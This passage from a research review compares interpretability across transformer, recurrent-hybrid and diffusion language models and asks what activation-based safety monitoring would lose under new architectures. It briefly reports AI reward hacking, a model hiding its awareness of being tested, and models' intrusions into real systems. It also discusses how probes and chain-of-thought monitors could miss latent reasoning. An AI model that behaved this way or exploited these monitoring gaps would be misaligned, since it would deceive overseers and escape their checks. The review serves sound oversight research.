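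That conclusion doesn't follow, because two separately trained models can represent identical features with unaligned directions. The directions here are unaligned, since the best of 50 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would also score about 0.08. For models of different widths, Zhou and colleagues instead compared which vocabulary tokens each feature promotes. On that measure, the best matches between MDLM and Dream averaged 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the attribute and which model the search started from. MDLM and SEDD share a vocabulary, so the same measure would have been a fairer test of them too.

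Matching features also need not have the same function. Mohan and colleagues knocked out activations related to factual knowledge in Mamba and in GPT-2 small. On prompts about capital cities, Mamba's perplexity rose from 40 to 231, while GPT-2's fell from 121 to 79. They interpret this as a sign that Mamba concentrates facts in a few overlapping places. But GPT-2's predictions improved for seven of the nine kinds of fact, which suggests that the knockout missed whatever GPT-2 uses to recall them. The two models were also trained on different text.

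### The same algorithm in different places

Wang and colleagues also traced induction in Mamba, using sequences of the form A B … A, which the model should continue with B. They used path patching with a corrupted text that had another token in place of B. Corrupting the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered B's logit by 8 to 10, whether the two A's were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Doing the same to layer 20, the next most important layer, lowered it by no more than 2.

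Within layer 17, almost all of the effect came from what entered the recurrence one token after B. There, the convolution had combined A and B into a single entry, which the model later retrieved when it saw A again. In a transformer, the previous-token head puts the information about A at B's position. Patching the input to Mamba's recurrence at that position changed the logit by at most 0.01, so an experimenter who patched only there would have missed the effect.

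Wang and colleagues call the algorithm the same because both models join neighbouring tokens, store the result and look it up later. The position, components and number of layers differ. The small Mamba models that Arora and colleagues trained showed the same delay, but those in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* did not, so the delay isn't a fixed feature of the architecture.

Whether two circuits match therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two programming languages. Both models had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers, and the circuits built up differently over depth. A dispute over modular addition, a standard toy task, also involved the level of description. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on identical data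 had learned unrelated circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) replied that all the architectures it studied use the same class of solution when the solutions are described by the geometric shapes that activations form.

Researchers can use an algorithm shared across architectures as a hypothesis about a new one. The new architecture probably has a join-and-retrieve mechanism, but the experimenter still has to find it.

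### Which circuits survive conversion to diffusion

Pythia and Mamba were trained separately, but many diffusion models start from a trained autoregressive model. Researchers can therefore study what happens to a circuit when the training method changes. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo) studies two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA.

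They chose four tasks. In two of them, identifying an indirect object and naming a year later than one in the prompt, the earlier text largely determines the answer. The other two depend on the sequence as a whole. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24. In infilling, it must supply a missing phrase that fits the words on both sides.

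For each task, they took 500 examples that both models in a pair had solved and scored every connection with edge attribution patching. Their version averages gradients along a path between the corrupted and the clean input instead of using the gradient at one point. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model, counted how many the two models shared, and computed the average depth of the circuit,

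depth = Σ_l l·A_l / Σ_l A_l,

where A_l is the total score in layer l. If layer 2 has a score of 3 and layer 20 has a score of 1, the average depth is 6.5. The table converts their overlap scores into approximate numbers of shared connections.

| Task | Qwen2.5 and Dream: shared | Average depth, before → after | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA: shared | Average depth, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
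| Indirect object | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps the old circuits for tasks where the earlier text is enough and reorganises them for tasks where the model has to consider the whole sequence. The results on the indirect object task and Countdown fit this well. Removing the connections that both models use for indirect objects cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing as many unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The diffusion model relies on its early layers for Countdown, since silencing selected components in layers 2 to 8 cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while silencing control components left it at 89.4%.

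The other two tasks fit the proposed split less clearly. Dream shares more connections with Qwen on infilling than on indirect objects, which doesn't match the split. The depth figures match it better, but the size of the shift for infilling is uncertain. Dream's average depth was 3.8 in the main experiment, which used three denoising steps, but 10.6 and 10.7 in a separate check with two and four steps.

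Overlap also depends on which corrupted prompt is used. A harder corruption for the indirect object task raised the number of connections shared by Qwen and Dream from about 324 to 561. Having few shared connections does not necessarily mean there is a new mechanism, since Makou and colleagues found circuits in Pythia that looked different but could perform each other's function.

### Tools carried from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

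The follow-up experiments on DiffusionGemma from August 2026 tested reuse directly. They first compared the activations of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma on the same texts. Similarity fell considerably with depth, partly because of the additional training and partly because DiffusionGemma was allowed to attend in both directions. The drop appeared in both cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Rotation doesn't affect CKA, so the two models' representations differ by more than a rotation.

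They then applied tools fitted on Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma without changing them:

- Probes for 56 concepts, each trained to tell apart two kinds of text, separated them almost as well in DiffusionGemma.
- Steering vectors for 11 concepts, such as happiness, still pushed the text the intended way. A judge who didn't know which text was which compared the result of adding each vector with the result of subtracting it.
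- The Jacobian lens still ranked the expected intermediate concepts among its top 20 tokens about as often.

Both results can be true because the similarity measures compare whole activations, while each tool uses only a small part of one. Suppose a happy text gives the activation (1, 3, 0) in Gemma and (1, 0, 3) in DiffusionGemma, and a sad text gives (−1, 3, 0) and (−1, 0, 3). The cosine similarity between the two models is only 0.1 for either text, yet a probe that uses only the first coordinate separates happy from sad perfectly in both. CKA subtracts the average activation, so this particular difference would not lower it. It would fall if the large coordinates also varied from text to text in different ways in the two models. Further training can therefore change most of an activation without changing the directions that matter for a given concept.

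A tool can transfer well on these tests and still not be ready to use. The tests measure how well a probe ranks texts, but a monitor also needs a threshold. If Gemma's probe gives 3 to texts with the concept and −1 to the others, an alarm set at 1 works. If DiffusionGemma's scores are 0.5 and −3.5, the ranking is still perfect, but the alarm never sounds. The tests also use complete texts, so the probes may do worse on a canvas that still contains random tokens.

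Steering needs its own test, because a direction can work well for probing but poorly for steering, or the reverse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports an example in a Gemma model, using the difference between average activations on true and false statements. This direction barely separated true statements from false ones (area under the curve 0.596), but adding it to the model's activations still changed the model's answers.

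Some tools also carry over better than others. Engels and colleagues had trouble with the logit lens at intermediate layers. The Jacobian lens may do better because it maps each layer to the final one before decoding.

### Inherited or rediscovered?

DiffusionGemma began with Gemma 4's weights, so if its happiness direction matches Gemma's, the most likely reason is that further training did not change it. A match would help anyone who wants to reuse a probe, but it would be little evidence that diffusion models learn the same features independently. The study of Dream and DiffuLLaMA acknowledges the same limitation.

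Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, tried to separate the effect of diffusion training from that of inherited weights. They compared Qwen2.5, Dream, which inherits Qwen's weights, and LLaDA, which was trained from random weights. In LLaDA, activations barely changed from one layer to the next over layers 1 to 13, with cosine similarity above 0.95. Neither Qwen nor Dream had such a plateau, and Dream's profile closely followed Qwen's through the whole network.

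To check whether the plateau mattered, Goel and colleagues skipped the layers that changed the activations least. LLaDA kept over 90% of its performance on maths and coding with six of its 32 layers skipped. Dream kept about 78% and Qwen about 63% with two of 28 layers skipped. Dream therefore resembles its parent model, Qwen, in how it distributes computation across its layers, even though its circuit for Countdown has moved.

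Goel and colleagues attribute the plateau to diffusion training, but LLaDA is a single model that differs from Qwen in training data and depth as well as objective, and their comparison can't rule out those other differences as the cause. A different profile over layers also doesn't mean that the features are different. LLaDA recalls facts at much the same sites as Llama 3, although the information at those sites differs.

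Neither Pythia nor Mamba started from the other's weights, so neither inherited its features from the other. Comparing them gives the best evidence here that separate designs learn similar features, but both models are small, and the comparison doesn't test whether a tool fitted to one would work on the other. Researchers have had to fit a linear map between separately trained models before moving parts between them, as when they exchanged recurrent blocks between Qwen and Granite.

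Shared weights don't guarantee that interpretability tools can be reused, since one of Dream's SAEs stopped working after instruction tuning. Converting a finished model to diffusion takes much less compute than training a diffusion model from scratch, so developers may well prefer it. Transformer tools are most likely to work on these converted models. For a model trained from scratch, like LLaDA, researchers should expect to refit every probe and lens, and to use transformer circuits only as starting points.

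## What would safety work lose if frontier systems adopted these designs?

What safety work would lose depends on which designs developers adopt, whether they convert existing models or train new ones, and how much that work relies on reading a model's internals.

### Which models already use them

Hybrids are already common among open models. Afendulev and colleagues count Jamba, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 among the strong recent ones, and IBM, NVIDIA and Moonshot AI have released others. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released a suite of five hybrids for researchers, described in *Introducing Olmicro*. Diffusion models are less established, but in *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) converted four Qwen3.5 hybrids into diffusion models, combining the two designs.

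| Model | Developer | How positions exchange information | How it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer | One token at a time |
| Granite-4.0-H | IBM | Mamba-2, with attention in 4 of 40 layers | One token at a time |
| Nemotron-3.5 | NVIDIA | Mamba-2 and attention | One token at a time |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | Linear and full attention | One token at a time |
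| Olmicro | Ai2 | 80% Gated DeltaNet layers, 20% attention | One token at a time |
| DiffusionGemma | Google DeepMind | Attention | In canvases of 256 tokens |
| dQwen3.5 | University of Texas at Austin | Gated DeltaNet and two-way attention | By filling in masks |

Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 as an experimental model with up to four times faster output on dedicated GPUs, according to the announcement that gihyo.jp (2026) reproduces. In the launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) rate its quality below that of the standard Gemma 4, which they recommend to anyone who needs the best results. Google is therefore offering it for speed and not as a replacement for Gemma 4.

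To make dQwen3.5, Xue and colleagues removed the causal mask from the attention layers, which are a quarter of the layers that mix positions, and left the Gated DeltaNet layers running from left to right. After training on 50 billion tokens, the largest version outscored LLaDA, Dream and a coding version of Dream on four of seven benchmarks. LLaDA's training used 2.3 trillion tokens and Dream's conversion used 580 billion. Some of dQwen3.5's advantage may come from its newer parent model.

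Anyone interpreting dQwen3.5 would face the problems of both diffusion and recurrent models. In the 9-billion-parameter version, a word to the right of a blank can influence it only through eight of the 32 layers. The other 24 recompute their recurrent states as the canvas changes, so 64 denoising steps produce 1,536 states for every position.

Attention is unlikely to disappear soon. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers learn much more slowly than attention to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back, and predicts that hybrids will need some attention until linear layers get better at this. Small attention-free models can still come close to a transformer on ordinary text. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) distilled the transformer Pythia-1B into a Mamba-like model with a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the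 original, though gaps remained on some tasks.

Much less is public about the leading closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI generally don't publish the architectures of their flagship systems, so outsiders can't rule out that some contain recurrent layers. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes transformers and mixture-of-experts models as the standard frontier designs. Google previewed a closed model called Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, but Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recalls no further announcement about it before the open release a year later. Inception Labs' Mercury is another closed diffusion model.

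### What safety work gets from internals

A change in models' internals would matter much more to safety work because that work relies on reading those internals as well as on what models write and do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. They aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including its models' intrusions into real systems, because these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

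One such translation tool is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It starts as two copies of the target model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Someone reading only the transcript could have missed those cases.

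Safety work also uses simpler tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. The probes work in real time, so a developer could use them during training or deployment.

Demand for interpretability tools is growing because the alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than its predecessor's. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expect the current foundations of oversight more broadly to erode unless someone intervenes. Their May 2026 report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews.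 AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet know their limits well.

A change of architecture could therefore disrupt activation-based monitoring just as developers come to depend on it more. The disruption would be limited for now, because developers use activation monitors alongside other safeguards. It would be more serious if a developer had already replaced other checks with them.

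### The cost of refitting

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives an idea of the resources a full set of interpretability tools can require. It provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the chat versions. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as in the largest Gemma 3 model. Training a small network on saved activations takes much less compute per parameter than training a language model, so this ratio doesn't measure relative compute.

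Interpretability tools like Gemma Scope 2 could take more training and storage to build for the new designs. A diffusion version that followed *DLM-Scope* would need separate autoencoders for masked and visible positions, and training data that covered many levels of masking. For a recurrent model, storage could be the bigger problem. If most of Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes were residual activations, saving the same number of full recurrent states, each 32 times as large, as in Mamba, would take about 3,500 petabytes. Researchers can avoid much of this storage by studying single writes to the state, as *WriteSAE* does, because one key and one value fully determine a Gated DeltaNet write.

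But few safety applications need a complete set. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it advises starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought. Probes and steering vectors take relatively little compute to refit, and those fitted to Gemma 4 kept much of their effect on DiffusionGemma without refitting.

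Lenses also require fairly few resources. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an improved Jacobian lens, groups a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, mostly to discard clusters that give poor readings. This might help with Mamba-2, whose derivatives vary greatly between contexts. But the result is still a single matrix per layer, so it can't switch to a different reading when the context changes.

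Natural language autoencoders would be harder to adapt to these designs. Each one needs two copies of the target model, so the compute required grows with the model's size. The method also reconstructs one residual-stream vector at a time and has no obvious place for a recurrent state. Diffusion models would also complicate the training, which uses reinforcement learning and so usually relies on the probability of the text the model wrote. An autoregressive model can compute that probability exactly, but a masked diffusion model normally has to estimate it. For a converted model such as DiffusionGemma, developers could try using copies of the autoregressive parent to describe the new model's activations.

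So the total in Gemma Scope 2 probably overstates how much a developer would have to redo to keep basic monitoring. Deciding which parts of the model to monitor is the more serious difficulty. Refitting a residual-stream probe on a hybrid is easy, but the probe could miss information that the model carries in its recurrent state.

### Small models and borrowed software

Most of the circuit work on these designs used small models or artificial tasks, such as looking up words in a short dictionary. These experiments help separate mechanisms, but auditors of a frontier hybrid would want evidence about deception, awareness of being tested and attempts to hide actions, and computing power can't make up for its absence. Paulo and colleagues' probes for suppressed knowledge came closer to these topics.

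Researchers now have better test models. Ai2 designed Olmicro to bring the approach of Pythia, the suite used in many transformer studies, to newer models. Pythia's largest model scores at about chance on the knowledge test MMLU and has a context limit of 2,048 tokens. Olmicro's models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and context limits of up to 64,000 tokens. Ai2 released the training data and 1,707 checkpoints, so researchers could track how retrieval is split between recurrence and attention during training and check whether the split is the same at all five model sizes.

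Every Olmicro model is a hybrid, so the suite has no pure transformer for comparison. The dQwen3.5 release includes a partial substitute, a diffusion model that Xue and colleagues made from the transformer Qwen3-1.7B with the same conversion recipe. Excluding embeddings and output layers, it is almost the same size as their 2-billion-parameter hybrid. The two models have different parent models and tokenisers, so a difference in results wouldn't necessarily come from the architecture. Neither release provides much evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

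Software is a smaller problem because developers have to write and test the code only once for each design, and others can reuse it. But its failures can be hard to notice. Many public implementations ignore a restored recurrent state, so a safety team using one could wrongly conclude that the state held nothing relevant.

Researchers may also need to redesign their experiments. Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability studies measure behaviour by the next token, such as whether a model answers "yes" or "no" to a malicious request. A diffusion model may predict both the refusal and the words after it in one step, then change some of them, so the experimenter has to decide which positions count as the answer and when they count as final.

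Some of the difficulty would remain if developers stayed with transformers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each activation to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Barez and colleagues warn that a patch in one layer can change the routing in later layers, which makes it hard to tell the patch's direct effect from the effect of switching experts. This problem affects mixture-of-experts transformers as much as hybrids or DiffusionGemma, so it shouldn't count against the newer designs.

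### How long the first audit takes

Engels and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability and text-diffusion teams, published an audit of DiffusionGemma in the month of its release, and the follow-up experiments came two months later. Interpretability work on other designs took longer. Gu and Dao introduced Mamba in 2023, and the first work on its hidden attention and factual recall followed in 2024, but Wang and Reid didn't publish their lens for its recurrent state until 2026. LLaDA appeared in 2025, and *DLM-Scope* trained autoencoders on it in 2026.

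These gaps don't predict how long the same work would take on a frontier model. Mamba was mainly a research model, and a widely used system would attract more effort. A developer can also start before release, with access to the weights and the people who built the model. But outside researchers can't patch or probe a closed model's activations without the developer's help.

The length of the delay also matters less if the developer converts an existing model, because the developer can immediately run the old model's probes on the new one and compare the probes' scores on labelled texts. If the developer trains a model from random weights, it has to make new probes first.

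### Would developers move to reasoning in vectors?

Readable text would be harder to replace than a set of probes, because it lets people and other models check the reasoning without access to activations. Most of the designs here keep that text, and so far people can read most of what matters in DiffusionGemma's vectors.

The larger concern is latent reasoning, or "neuralese", in which a model carries a long chain of thought in vectors. Rauno Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) gives six arguments for expecting a shift to this kind of reasoning and seven against. As a rough boundary, Arike counts a model as neuralese if it can perform more than 10,000 serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, before information has to pass through something people can understand.

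By Arike's count, each transformer layer performs five serial operations, so a 94-layer Qwen3 model performs 470 in one pass. A diffusion model with 32 layers and 48 denoising steps would perform 7,680, which is under the boundary even if people could read nothing between steps. With 94 layers, it would perform 22,560. A 94-layer model that fed its hidden state back to itself, as COCONUT does, would cross the boundary on its 22nd pass.

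The main argument for a shift is that text discards information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, roughly one number at the precision commonly used in training. A residual stream with 4,096 such numbers can hold nearly 4,000 times as much. Arike also argues that a model free to compute in vectors could do everything a model with a written chain of thought can do, and use hidden steps whenever they were more efficient.

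But a model may not need the extra capacity of vectors. A fixed vocabulary may keep the distinctions that matter, and discrete symbols may make errors easier to correct. Keeping only eight candidate tokens at each position didn't lower DiffusionGemma's benchmark scores, which is some evidence for this view. However, DiffusionGemma was trained from a model that already reasoned in text, and a model trained differently might make more use of its vectors.

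Reasoning in text is also easier to train than reasoning in vectors. Pretraining data is language, often with the reasoning steps written out, and no comparable collection of vector reasoning exists. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, but a model can't do this if each position depends on a nonlinear function of the previous position's hidden state. Longer serial computation means developers can process fewer examples in a given training time.

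Mamba and Gated DeltaNet avoid the parallelism problem because their recurrences are linear in the state, so their spread is weak evidence that developers are ready to accept the drawbacks of latent reasoning. Latent reasoning could become more attractive as developers put more compute into post-training, where feedback usually applies to a whole answer and recurrent models have less of a disadvantage. Arike notes that companies had until recently used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, while xAI's Grok 4 seemed to use similar amounts for both.

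Early experiments with latent reasoning were somewhat encouraging. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that COCONUT matched a GPT-2 model with a written chain of thought on one logic test, at 98.8% accuracy, while using about a tenth as many tokens. On another test, it scored 97%, compared with 77.5%, with about a third as many tokens. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Arike counted the lack of a latent-reasoning model that worked at scale as evidence against a shift. DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters and passes vectors between steps, weakens that point slightly, but it still writes ordinary text at the end of every canvas.

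Readable reasoning has commercial value too, because users can see why a model misunderstood an instruction and developers can detect misuse. Arike doubts that companies would keep it for safety's sake if latent reasoning turned out to be much more capable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked frontier developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to consider how their design choices affect monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum goes a little further and advises developers, all else being equal, to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability can offer similar insight. This advice doesn't cover what developers should do if the less readable design performs better.

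Arike reached no firm conclusion, but thought transformers were slightly more likely to last than two prediction markets implied. At the time, one market gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI systems would mainly use text, and the other gave a 91% chance that transformers would still lead language modelling in 2026. The first forecast matters more for oversight, because even a transformer can be trained to reason in vectors rather than text.

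### What could become easier

The best reason to expect many tools to keep working is that existing models can be converted to the new designs. Xue and colleagues list seven projects that turned autoregressive models into diffusion models using 65 to 580 billion training tokens, compared with roughly 2 to 12 trillion for diffusion models trained from scratch. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites several methods for converting models to hybrids. But Ai2 trained Olmicro as a hybrid from the start, so this reason applies less widely to hybrids than to diffusion models.

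A recurrent state is also compact, because it doesn't grow with the length of the text. The states in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba's 64 layers hold about 5.2 million numbers in total. Pythia-2.8b stores 163,840 numbers in its attention cache for every token, so its cache reaches the same size after 32 tokens and is 64 times larger after 2,048. In principle, an auditor could inspect everything Mamba's recurrence carries forward from a long text by examining those 5.2 million numbers.

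A recurrent state's smaller memory isn't necessarily easier to read, because the state blends its entries. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state in hybrids doesn't act as an addressable memory for retrieval. An auditor can't simply look up what the model stored about a particular sentence. Hybrids also keep an attention cache, which grows with the text.

Diffusion models produce drafts that an autoregressive model doesn't have, such as the canvases in which DiffusionGemma wrote a number before replacing it with "Gold". With an average of 12 denoising steps per canvas, a monitor would have about 3,000 predictions to read for each one. Willison measured DiffusionGemma producing 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, so a monitor that has to stop a harmful action may have time to check only some of the drafts.

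### Auditing each architecture on release

Engels and colleagues propose that developers audit the transparency of any new architecture that moves more computation into vectors. They don't find DiffusionGemma itself worrying, and present their study partly as a precedent for such audits. Many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy) rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, and an audit would test whether that reliance still makes sense for a new design. The study's measurements of opaque serial depth and monitorability should carry over to latent-reasoning models with little change.

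Taylor and colleagues make the broader recommendation that developers report changes in the properties oversight depends on and preserve those properties by design. This would cover changes that don't involve a new architecture, such as training that makes an existing model write down less of its reasoning.

An audit at release may lead to extra monitoring but is unlikely to change the architecture, because the developer has already paid for the training run and has a strong incentive to ship. Developers could apply Sheffield and colleagues' depth rule before training to decide which designs need closer study, then run the experiments on early checkpoints. They would still have to repeat the audit after further training, since a model can learn to put more into its vectors without any change in architecture.

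The DiffusionGemma audit would also need more tests for a hybrid, which stores information in both a recurrent state and an attention cache. A hybrid that writes one token at a time could pass tests of serial depth and monitorability even if the developer's probes read the wrong store. Auditors would have to replace each store separately and check whether the probes detect the change. They would also have to transplant activations, not just remove them, because removal alone can hide a block's role, as it did in *Who Asks, Who Answers*.
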